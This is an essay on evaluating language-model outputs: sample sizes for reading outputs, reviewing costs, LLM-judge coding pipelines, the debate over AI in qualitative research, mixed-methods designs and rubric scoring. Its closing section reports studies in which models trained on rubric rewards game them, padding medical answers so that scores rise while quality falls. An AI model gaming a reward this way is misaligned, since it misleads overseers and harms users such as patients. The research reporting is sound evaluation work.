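A sample of only errors gives each type of failure's share of the errors. To get its share of all outputs, the evaluator multiplies by the error rate. Missed indirect requests are 50% of B's errors, and B's error rate is 4%, so they are 2% of its outputs. Skipping this step can reverse a comparison between models. If another model made 200 errors per thousand outputs and a quarter were missed indirect requests, they would be a smaller share of its errors than of B's, but it would miss 50 per thousand outputs while B misses 20.

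Samples based on user complaints or unusually long conversations are good for finding problems, but nobody knows each output's chance of being selected, so the evaluator can't weight the counts to estimate how common those problems are across all outputs. Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, recommends keeping some random transcripts in every batch, partly to catch failures that users don't report.

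### Five versions of one question

All these calculations assume that the outputs are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by rewording each test item several times. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others, so five failures may provide little more evidence than one.

If each item has m versions and results for the same item have correlation r, n outputs give as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, a hundred outputs from 20 messages in five versions each give as much information as about 33 independent outputs. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tests whether models refer people to professional support, takes the most cautious approach. Its researchers reworded each item from two questionnaires on depression and anxiety five times, averaged the results into 42 symptom groups, and treated each group as a single observation.

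The correction can be large on ordinary benchmarks too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only about 10%.

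### Why 385 configuration files?

In many studies, researchers read about 385 outputs. A recent example is *Doc2CI* (Ghaleb, 2026), which examined configuration files for continuous integration services, which automatically build and test code after each change. Ghaleb had 16 models write a file for each of 3,363 task descriptions from the documentation of four such services, producing 53,808 files. A researcher then read 385 of them and open-coded the faults.

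The number comes from the formula for estimating a share to within a margin of error e:

n = z²p(1 − p)/e² = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2.

Here p is 0.5 because that value requires the largest sample, and e is five percentage points. The size of the pool hardly matters. Correcting for it would reduce the sample from 385 to 382, and a pool of a million files would still require only 385.

The reader judged 41.3% of the files usable as they were or after trivial edits, although no model matched the documentation's own file more than 3.1% of the time. The five-point margin applies only to this overall figure. For CircleCI, one of the four services, the reader found 26.7% of 90 files usable, which gives an interval of about 19% to 37%. Each model contributed only about 24 files, so a model with half its files usable could have a true rate from 31% to 69%.

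Ghaleb warns that the resulting taxonomy shows the range of failures and how they vary, "not their frequency in the generated outputs", because the sample weights every model equally rather than by how much it produced. This seems too cautious within the benchmark. Every model produced the same number of files, and the sample followed the services' shares of the benchmark, so its proportions should be close to those of the whole pool. The warning matters more for real use, where developers may rely heavily on two or three of the models and ask for different things from those in the documentation.

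The reader recorded 560 faults in the 385 files, and 36.1% of those faults were misinterpretations of the task. The percentage of files with a misinterpretation could be higher or lower, depending on how the faults were spread across the files.

Ghaleb also examined 86 cases to find out why models' similarity scores differed so much on the same task. In 59% of them, the main reason was that some models wrote a short fragment and others wrote a complete file. These cases came from the 852 descriptions with the widest gaps between models, about a quarter of the benchmark, so the 59% can't be generalized to the rest.

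### What reading costs

Short outputs take little time to read. *AI Evals* suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change to a product, or roughly a minute each. Agents' transcripts take much longer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts each read 289 runs, averaging 14 minutes on runs of about 8 steps and 31 minutes on runs of about 33 steps. Their reading took 346 hours in total. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure in which one person spends 35 minutes labelling a run and four others spend 20 minutes each checking it. Each run therefore takes 115 minutes of work, which costs $38 at $20 an hour.

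These times show what it would cost to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% or a 1% failure:

| Material | Time per output | 59 outputs | 299 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outputs, one reader | about 1 min | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Runs of about 8 steps, one expert | 14 min | 14 hours | 70 hours |
| Runs of about 33 steps, one expert | 31 min | 30 hours | 155 hours |
| Runs with one labeller and four checkers | 115 min | 113 hours | 573 hours |

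Some transcripts are too long to read this way. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, failed runs averaged 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at a normal speed. The researchers used a language model to suggest where to look, and a person then checked each suggestion.

Specialists' time can cost far more than $20 an hour. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract, for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed. Experts may still be worth the higher rate, because a reader who misses half the instances of a fault has to read twice as many outputs to find it. An expert who recognises every instance therefore costs no more overall at twice the hourly rate.

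An evaluator with a fixed number of hours must also choose between reading more outputs and having more people read each one. In sixty hours, one expert could read 116 of the longer runs, with a 90% chance of seeing a failure that affects 2% of them. Three experts sharing those hours and reading the same runs could cover only 38, with a 54% chance of seeing the failure, but the evaluator would learn how far they agree. As a compromise, Ghaleb had one person code all 385 files and a second person independently judge 77 of them.

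### When reading is not worth it

Nielsen and Landauer compared the value of the next problem found with the cost of finding it. For a medium-large software project, they assumed 41 problems, a benefit of $15,000 from each one found, and a cost of $1,000 per extra test user. The fifteenth user would reveal 0.07 new problems on average, worth about $1,060, and the sixteenth would reveal 0.05, worth about $730. On those assumptions, the team should stop at fifteen users. The value per problem is the hardest of these figures to estimate. For a small in-house tool, they put it at $1,000, which lowered the best number of test users to seven.

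Reading outputs to find errors that a simple program can catch also wastes time. About 29% of Ghaleb's files broke the formal rules for their service, and a validator can find all of those in seconds. Developers should also fix obvious gaps, such as an instruction they forgot to give the model, before paying anyone to read the failures those gaps cause.

Reading is a poor way to measure small differences between models. An evaluator would have to read separate samples of about 6,000 outputs from each of two models to reliably detect the difference between a fault rate of 20% and one of 18%. A good enough automatic metric would be far cheaper.

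Reading random outputs can't rule out very rare but serious failures. To have a 95% chance of finding a failure that affects one message in 10,000, an evaluator would have to read about 30,000 outputs, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. It would be better to write messages designed to provoke the failure. Such a test can show that the failure is possible, but not how often patients would encounter it.

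## Can language models do the qualitative reading?

A language model can read long agent transcripts far faster than an expert, and researchers have built tools that use one for some or all of the reading. How much to trust the results depends on the task and on how much of the work people check.

### Notes, clusters and counts

The usual pipeline has three steps. An LLM judge reads each output and writes a short note on what is wrong with it. A model or a clustering program groups the notes into categories. A model then matches every output to the categories, which gives a count for each category. These steps resemble open coding, axial coding and applying a codebook, but no person has to read an output.

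For model B's twenty misses, a judge might write twenty versions of "failed to recognise that the message was urgent". Each note would be true, but clustering them would produce a single category of twenty misses, which gives the evaluator no information beyond the score. The human reader found "indirect request" by comparing messages. A judge that sees one message at a time can't make those comparisons, so its notes have to be specific enough for the clustering step to find the pattern.

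*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from IBM that follows this pipeline. The judge gives each response a score and a written critique, with or without a reference answer. The tool sets aside responses with a full score and shortens the critiques of the rest. A model then lists the recurring issues and merges duplicates, and the tool matches each critique to the issues it mentions. Users can open an issue and read the responses linked to it.

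In one test, GPT-4o judged Mixtral 8x7B's answers to GSM8K's word problems and found fault with 21.6% of them. Of all answers, 13.2% had calculation errors and 11.8% misread the problem. The rates for the nine listed issues add up to about 47%, so a faulty answer had a little over two issues on average. Some issues are hard to tell apart. For example, the two most common on TechQA, a set of technical support questions, were "Omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3%) and "Lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%).

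Yehudai and colleagues also compare Mixtral with a stronger model, Phi-4, and describe omitted links as a problem unique to Mixtral. But the tool drew up a separate list of issues for each model. Phi-4 may have omitted links too, and the tool may have filed the judge's notes about them under "Lacks completeness and necessary details". A fair comparison needs one list for both models, which the user can supply to the tool in advance.

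Twelve AI practitioners and researchers tried CLEAR and rated it on what appears to be a five-point scale. On average, they gave it 4.25 for saving time, 4.25 for improving on their current practice (manual inspection for three-quarters of them), and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some found the issues it reported vague or couldn't tell which mattered most. These ratings measure users' opinions of the tool, not whether the issues were correct, and in Pafla and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions of explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were.

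### A model checking a model

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, give the judge more information: the question, any reference answer, and correct answers by other models. The judge lists what a right answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. A model then sorts the labels into categories, which it revises as it processes more labels.

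The team applied this method, ErrorMap, to about 7,000 wrong answers, roughly a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. They used the results to build ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories ranging from logical errors to unjustified refusals. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out something the question required. If the labels are right, this matters to anyone who uses those benchmarks to test reasoning.

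The labels have a reported accuracy of 92%, but that was judged by another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Given an error, it chose the better fit between the assigned category and another picked at random, so guessing would score 50%. The test is also poor at detecting labels that are wrong but close. If every label were a near miss, such as "incomplete reasoning" for a logical error, the random alternative would be the correct category only one time in sixteen. A judge that always chose the closer label would therefore still choose the assigned one 94% of the time.

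Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared their categories with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors on one of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, and found a similar distribution. This is better evidence because people did the original coding. But category totals can match even when individual labels differ, as happened with the two coders of B's errors.

The team left out many classification tasks because a bare label gives the judge too little to analyse. B's outputs are also bare labels.

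### Where people stay in the process

People can stay involved at several points in the pipeline. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models that accept images often answer worse when a question is shown as an image of text. They kept control of the categories. GPT-5.2 read 1,000 errors and proposed 415 codes. It then compared further errors with the list, and a person approved or rejected every new code, merger or change of definition. They stopped when fifty errors in a row had added no code, though undiscovered kinds could still account for up to about 6% of errors. A person did the axial coding, and annotators who applied the finished categories reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.69.

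This saves people from writing hundreds of first labels, but they reviewed only changes to the list of codes. If GPT-5.2 misread an error and filed it under an existing code, nobody had to approve that choice. GPT-5.2 was also one of the seven models under study, so it coded some of its own mistakes.

The analysis did lead the team to a testable diagnosis, which was that models often skipped their working when given images. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 32 characters on average instead of 617. After the team trained it on its own written reasoning from the text versions, paired with the images, its accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. This improvement supports the diagnosis much better than agreement between annotators could, although a character count would have revealed the missing working.

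People can also write the codebook themselves, let a model apply it, and then look for its mistakes. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, did this with 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether projects were succeeding. The task of applying fixed codes to many texts would be the same if the texts were model outputs. GPT-4o applied six codes and reached an F1 of 0.74 to 1.00 in testing. One of the researchers then read 60 passages per code that the model had marked as positive, and found that up to half of them did not fit the code.

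The test contained an unusually high share of positive cases, which can make a model look much more precise than it is. Suppose a model finds 90% of the passages a code applies to and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. If the code applies to half of all passages, 95% of the ones the model marks are correct, but if it applies to only 4%, just 43% are.

Most of the false positives occurred because the model had ignored part of a code's definition or mistaken a debate about a criterion for a judgment based on it. The team described these errors in a second prompt, and GPT-4o then reread each positive passage together with its first rationale, with instructions to withdraw the code only if no valid reason for it remained.

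| Code | False positives among 60 audited | F1 after first pass | F1 after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market value | 47% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Community vitality | 12% | 0.92 | not reread |
| Corporate involvement | 8% | 0.94 | not reread |

The second pass helped most on the codes that the first had handled worst. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the estimates draw on audited positives and the team had used its audit to write the second prompt. When the second pass withdrew a positive label for mentor engagement, it was wrong about one time in five. It reread only the positives, about 15% of all passages, which saved work but meant it could not recover anything the first pass had missed. Dunivin and colleagues suggest also checking a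 sample of negatives when a code is common.

The audit also led the researchers to tighten their definition and correct some of their reference labels. They had not decided whether debating a criterion should count until they saw how often the model counted it, and they might not have noticed the ambiguity without reading the cases the model had marked positive. This is the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed.

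In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and people. They spent over an hour on each comparison and wrote down their reasons, which a clustering pipeline then grouped. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 most often lost because they had not followed instructions.

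OpenAI used the finding to write a prompt that made GPT-5 check its documents as images. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of the model's PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. This design is expensive, but the categories can still include faults that only a professional would notice, because the professional has already described them.

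### Marking against an expert's rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an output. If experts have written it, the judge doesn't have to work out what matters, only whether the output meets each criterion.

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND, a research organisation, on four sets of expert-graded texts. They measured how far a model's marks were from the experts' as a percentage of the marking scale. Given the whole rubric in one prompt, GPT-4.1 was off by 13.4% on school essays and 12.0% on answers about specialised biology, while non-experts with the same rubrics were off by 15.9% and 18.7%. The difference on biology was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between graders.

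Dev and colleagues estimate that the model costs less than a thousandth as much as the people it was compared with, but there were only three of them per task, all non-experts. The study therefore supports using a model to replace non-experts who mark from an expert's rubric. It doesn't show that a model can replace the expert, whose rubric both the model and the non-experts used and whose marks were the standard of correctness.

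More elaborate prompts usually didn't help. When a model broke the rubric down into weighted subcriteria, errors increased for all five models on both sets where the team tried it. Marking each criterion separately as met or unmet reduced errors on biology for the three smaller models but increased them for the two larger ones. The samples are too small to support a firm conclusion about that difference.

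One of the four sets consisted of logs from agents that tried to obtain a DNA sequence through a supplier's interface. Such logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Biologists graded seventy of them from 0 to 6, and GPT-4.1's marks were off by only 0.23 points on average. With another prompt, four of the models made the same errors, averaging 1.1 points, probably because they gave every log the same mark. GPT-4.1's error was much smaller, so its marks must have reflected real differences between the runs.

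However, a score from 0 to 6 shows only how well an agent did. To learn why it failed, a person can check the passages that a model picks out, as in the *SearchAuditor* study.

*GDPval*'s experts also judged style and appearance, so they had no simple rubric to apply. OpenAI trained a grader to imitate their choices. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Guessing between two pieces of work would produce agreement of roughly 50%, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the above-chance agreement that a second expert would. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts. They also excluded twelve of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example when the task required internet access or the work contained sounds other than speech.

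### Human and model thematic analysis compared

Thematic analysis is a harder test because the analyst has to decide what matters in the material. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, used 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. Four experienced researchers compared people's codes for interview passages with a model's, without knowing which were which. They preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 comparisons (61%).

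One of the four evaluators accounts for most of that preference, having chosen the model 20 times out of 23. The other three chose it 38 times out of 72, or about half the time. Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that the model's polished wording helped it. The model's prompt also included the description of excellent codes from the evaluators' rubric, while the human codes came from an earlier study. Even so, experts who weren't told which codes were the model's found them roughly as good as the human ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models can't do qualitative coding at all.

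In a separate round, the evaluators rated the model's codes from 1 to 4. The highest average, 3.21, was for explaining why a passage mattered, and the lowest, 2.59, was for balancing surface meaning with deeper meaning. The model's instructions were to code the surface meaning, which partly explains the low score. The evaluators also warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better.

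*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared a whole thematic analysis by a researcher with expertise in disability with one by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both followed Braun and Clarke's phases, working from interviews in which 31 disabled university students discussed a robot and a voice assistant designed to support them. Their groupings of the same remarks had an agreement score of 0.23 for both themes and subthemes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

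The researcher's and Claude's codes were the closest in meaning on average, and their subthemes and themes were less similar. The researcher's theme "power dynamics", for instance, was spread fairly evenly across three of Claude's themes. Markelius and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable for first codes than for abstract interpretation. That is plausible, but two people would probably also differ more on themes, because codes stay close to the speaker's words while themes depend on what each analyst finds important. With only one human analysis, the study can't show how much of the disagreement is specific to the model.

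Markelius also closely read six remarks: the three for which the researcher's and Claude's codes were most alike, and the three for which they were least alike. Claude's codes tended to paraphrase a prominent detail instead of interpreting the remark. When a student worried that robots might have biases such as "sexism, racism, and ableism", the researcher coded the remark as "Concern over ableism and other biases". Claude coded it as "Concern about AI bias and discrimination", leaving out the word "ableism", which is a serious omission in a study of disabled students.

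Other cases are less clear. One student found the robot lifelike at first but then couldn't continue with the questions. The researcher coded this as "Lifelike", while Claude coded it as "Robot interrupts before user finishes speaking", which many readers would consider closer to the complaint. Markelius was the only rater and rated only Claude's codes, so the six cases illustrate Claude's tendency to paraphrase but don't show that people paraphrase less.

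Models did worse when they had to find themes in a large set of short texts. In *Evaluating the Quality of AI-generated outputs for textual analysis with GRACE*, Bondaronek, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied ten methods to 1,044 free-text responses and scored the results for qualities such as nuance and usefulness. Language models working alone did very poorly. The best method was latent Dirichlet allocation, an older statistical technique that groups words that often occur together, which scored 2.6 out of 5. Copilot scored 2.5 when given the output of a similar technique.

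None of these scores is good, and Bondaronek and colleagues conclude that every method still needs human interpretation. Their result conflicts less with that of Martinez Montes and colleagues than it seems to, because writing a code for one interview answer is easier than finding themes across a thousand responses. Martinez Montes and colleagues also had models build themes, but they worked interview by interview and then merged the results. They chose the most promising of five sets of themes before the experts scored it. The experts rated most of its nine themes well but wanted to merge the weakest into another.

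### Must a person do the interpreting?

In December 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries published an open letter against using generative AI in reflexive work. In the letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues (2025) argue that such analysis requires a subjective, positioned and reflexive researcher. Glessmer (2026) lists the letter's three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs humans to do it, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content. Jowsey and colleagues call the third objection more ethical than methodological.

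The claim that models code qualitative data badly calls for different evidence from the claim that interpretation requires a person. Blind comparisons can test the first claim, and the answer may change with the model, the prompt and the task. The studies so far suggest that models write acceptable codes for short passages but are less reliable at building themes.

The claim that interpretation requires a person concerns the definition of reflexive analysis. In another post, Glessmer (2026) quotes Braun and Clarke's view that reflexive approaches "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". If they are right, an accuracy score can't count for or against a model. A model could produce exactly the same themes as a researcher and still not have done reflexive analysis, because nobody had worked through the material from their own standpoint.

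Jowsey and colleagues write that a model is "fundamentally incapable of genuinely making meaning from language" (quoted by Causal Map). This statement can support the claim that models will produce poor results or the claim that good results are not enough. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, replies that it contradicts what researchers find when they use these tools carefully. That is a good answer to the first claim, but it doesn't address the second.

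Other replies dispute the ban more than the reasons for it. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (March 2026), Greenhalgh endorses the concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm but denies that they justify rejecting all use. Greenhalgh distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person and asks who has authority over the interpretation. This position accepts much of what Jowsey and colleagues value but would allow a researcher to, say, have a model search for passages that contradict a theme. In *Beyond Binary Positions* (2026), Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues warn that total rejection would close off new methods and isolate qualitative research.

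Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI is not a single method, since researchers can configure many open models for their own purposes. Their point may help answer the ethical objection, because a small model on a researcher's own computer could use much less energy, but it is irrelevant to whether a person must do the interpreting.

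Counting model B's indirect requests isn't reflexive research, so the letter doesn't apply to it. The count needs correct labels, and a person can check a sample of them whether a human or a model assigned them. But evaluators still have a reason to read the outputs themselves, because people work out their criteria by judging outputs. If a model reads all of B's errors and produces a finished chart, nobody at the clinic will have had to decide whether "I don't know what to do" counts as a request for help. That decision belongs to the clinic, even if the model's labels are perfectly consistent.

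## How are qualitative findings and scores combined?

Suppose the clinic decides that "I don't know what to do" counts as an indirect request. The reader adds that rule to the codebook and applies it to all 100 urgent messages, including those the models caught. Twenty-five of them are indirect requests.

| Urgent messages found | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 20 of 25 (80%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
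| All other urgent messages | 60 of 75 (80%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| Total | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

If a share s of a clinic's urgent messages are indirect, a model's overall recall there is

recall = s × (recall on indirect requests) + (1 − s) × (recall on the rest).

Model A finds 80% of urgent messages regardless of s, the share of them that are indirect. Model B finds a fraction 1 − 0.8s, which equals 80% only when s is 25%. The two models tied because a quarter of the urgent messages in this test set happened to be indirect. At a clinic where the share is 10%, B would find 92% of urgent messages and be the better choice. At 40%, it would find 68%, fewer than A. The clinic can now choose between the models by estimating s from its own messages. Neither the F1 scores nor the codes alone would have made that choice possible.

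### Three designs

Social scientists call combining the two kinds of evidence in this way mixed-methods research. Creswell and Plano Clark wrote a standard textbook on it, and *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* summarises the three basic designs from the textbook's third edition. The designs differ mainly in which evidence comes first.

In an explanatory sequential design, the evaluator calculates scores and then reads outputs to explain them. The scores also help the evaluator choose which outputs to read. A and B have equal recall, so the most informative messages are those that one model caught and the other missed. There are between 30 and 40 of these, depending on how many of A's five missed indirect requests B also missed. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) is a small-scale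 example that used timings instead of scores. It timed software engineers on a modelling task with and without a language-model tool, and used interviews to explain the timings.

In an exploratory sequential design, the evaluator reads first and then builds a measure from what they find. Schuff and colleagues did this when they turned silent and unused facts into FARM and LOCA. *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (Fetters, Curry and Creswell, 2013) describes a larger example from medicine. To learn why fewer heart-attack patients die at some American hospitals than at others, researchers interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals with death rates in the top or bottom 5%. Staff at the hospitals with lower death rates treated mistakes as something to learn from. The researchers turned this and other themes into a 68-item survey, which 537 hospitals answered. Hospitals that encouraged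 clinicians to solve problems creatively had death rates 0.84 percentage points lower. This is only an association, but a sample of 11 hospitals would have been too small to show it.

In a convergent design, the evaluator does both kinds of work over the same period and compares the results at the end. One person might score a month of B's labels while a colleague interviews the receptionists, with neither seeing the other's results until both had finished. This keeps the scores from influencing what the interviewer hears. *Choosing a Mixed Methods Design*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the textbook, calls this design the most popular and probably the most challenging. The design needs people skilled in both kinds of work. The two sets of results may also be about different things, so the chapter advises planning both parts around the same concepts.

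The clinic's evaluation began as an explanatory design, since the equal F1 scores prompted the reading. It became exploratory when the reader's code turned into a new measure, recall on indirect requests. Combinations like this are common, but the evaluator has to notice the change because the two designs need different data. To explain a score, someone should read the outputs that produced it. The same chapter recommends testing a finding on a larger sample of different participants, so that the material that suggested the finding doesn't bias the numbers.

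### Why B needs a second test

B's 20% on indirect requests comes from the same messages that gave the reader the idea for the category, and the reader defined the category to fit B's misses. Knowing that B had missed a borderline message could have led the reader to label it "indirect", and each such label makes B look worse. The comparison is also lopsided because nobody built a category around A's misses.

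A reader who tries many categories can also find a pattern by luck. Suppose a feature unrelated to B's errors appears in 25 of the 100 urgent messages. On average, five of the twenty misses will have that feature, but about one time in forty, nine or more will, which puts recall on that subgroup at 64% or below. With twenty unrelated features of this kind, there is about a 40% chance that recall will be that low for at least one. Luck could easily explain the smaller gaps that evaluators more often report, but it can't explain a gap as large as B's, where one category covers all twenty misses.

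A fair test uses another 2,000 messages, which should contain about 200 urgent ones and 50 indirect requests. A nurse decides which are urgent. Two people who have not seen either model's labels then use the frozen codebook to mark the indirect ones. Suppose B finds 16 of the 50 and A finds 39. B's recall is now 32% rather than 20%, and the gap between the models is 46 points rather than 60. B's weakness is real but milder than it first appeared, and the second set of figures is the estimate to publish.

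### Setting scores beside findings

A joint display is a table or figure that puts each score next to the related qualitative finding. According to *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, a guide for nursing researchers, it also includes an interpretation of what the two mean together. Writing the interpretation is the hard part, and without it readers have to combine the results themselves.

Fetters and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In confirmation, the two kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. In expansion, they describe different aspects of the same thing. In discordance, they contradict each other. A joint display for the first 1,000 messages, with B on trial at the clinic, might look like this:

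| Score | Model A | Model B | What reading or interviews found | Taken together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on all urgent messages | 80% | 80% | B's misses are all indirect requests; A's have no common thread | Expansion: equal totals, different failures |
| Recall on indirect requests | 80% | 20% | Senders describe a danger without asking for help | Confirmation, but from the same messages, so it needs a fresh test |
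| Precision | 80% | 80% | Thirteen of B's false alarms use an alarming word about a routine matter, but B correctly ignores most such messages | Partial discordance: the words alone don't explain the false alarms |
| "Routine" messages that staff opened the same day | not on trial | 60 of 100 | A receptionist says she opens all of them | Discordance: some of B's misses may go unread |

The rows can also be combined. If staff open B's missed messages at the same rate as other "routine" ones, about eight of its twenty misses would wait until at least the next day. The clinic cares about that figure more than any other in the table, and estimating it requires both the recall and the software's record of opened messages.

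*The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* suggests including an image or video of the task beside the usability scores and users' perceptions. For a language model, the equivalent is one typical output per row, chosen by a stated rule so that the evaluator can't pick the most striking one.

### From a finding to a measurement

The simplest way to measure a finding is to label the items it applies to and score that subset separately, as the clinic did. This uses real messages, and the only extra work is labelling. However, a single yes-or-no label merges the reader's three codes for B's misses. A developer who fixed only the misses on messages phrased as questions would see recall improve without knowing that the other two kinds of miss remained.

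Real items often contain several cues, so a model can also get them right for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether two models, BERT and RoBERTa, could classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The models were almost equally accurate on labelled sentences containing a negation, at 91.5% and 93.9% respectively. But a sentence containing "not" can still be easy to classify from its other words. When the researchers wrote short sentences in which the negation decided the answer, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of them and RoBERTa 7.2%.

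Those sentences came from CheckList, a method the same paper introduced for building targeted test sets. The tester draws up a grid with language abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, as rows and three types of test as columns:

| Type of test | How it works | Example for urgent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with a known answer | "My son's rash is spreading and the phone line is engaged" should be urgent |
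| Invariance | A change that should not affect the answer | Adding "Thanks for all you do" should leave the label alone |
| Directional expectation | A change that should move the answer one way, or at least not the other | Adding "and it's getting worse" should not make the message less urgent |

Rewriting B's missed messages to ask for help outright is also an invariance test, because the patient's situation stays the same.

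Templates with slots for interchangeable words turn one idea into hundreds of test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to find basic failures in models that scored well. A reading model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD failed every case of one negation test. It answered "Mark" when told that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and asked who is not an actor.

In a user study of CheckList, eighteen practitioners, six per group, spent two hours looking for faults in a model. Those working unaided found 2.2 faults worth fixing on average, those given a list of abilities to consider found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the list. The groups were small and the participants judged the severity of their own findings, though someone else's ratings were nearly identical. The team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment model also found many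 unknown bugs in a session of about five hours, even though it had already tested the model extensively. The models are now obsolete, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes of wording to large language models.

A targeted test set does not measure how often failures occur in real use. If B fails 70% of templated messages, we can't infer how many real patients it will fail, because the tester chose how many messages of each kind to write. Two hundred sentences from one template are also close to a single observation. Passing a targeted test proves little too. The commercial models passed simple fairness checks such as "I am a black woman", and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail tests that simple.

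When the output is longer than a label, the evaluator can write the finding into a rubric. If the clinic also uses a model to draft replies, one criterion might be "Tells the patient to ring today, even if the patient did not ask for help." A rubric can cover qualities that exact-match scoring cannot, but it misses anything its writer forgot to include. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a model-written rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does so but contains a factual error elsewhere gets full marks.

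The usual way of scoring a rubric can also rank a reply that misses the most important criterion above one that meets it. Most evaluators add up the weights of the criteria a reply meets and divide by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending a patient to hospital and 2 points for each of ten smaller things, such as a reminder to drink water. A reply that covers everything except sending the patient to hospital gets 20 out of 30, while a reply that sends the patient to hospital and mentions four of the smaller things gets 18.

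### When developers aim at the new measure

Once a qualitative finding becomes a measure, developers soon start optimizing for it. B's developers could raise its recall on indirect requests to 100% by having it flag every message that describes a symptom without asking for anything, including hundreds of routine ones. The subset therefore needs routine messages with the same indirect wording, and the evaluator should report precision on it as well as recall.

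Training a model to maximize a combined rubric score can make its answers worse on criteria not used in training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give medical advice, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

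Cutting the answers by 42% made no difference to scores on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, the model recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also voids a group if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. A language model did all the marking, so the figures show a fall on the physicians' criteria but don't show whether physicians themselves would rate the answers lower. The harm also depended on the task. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's creative writing almost every time.

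In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had three stronger models check each criterion it newly credited. All three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the gaps in the rubric remained. Judges that had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models that pad their answers to satisfy completeness criteria.

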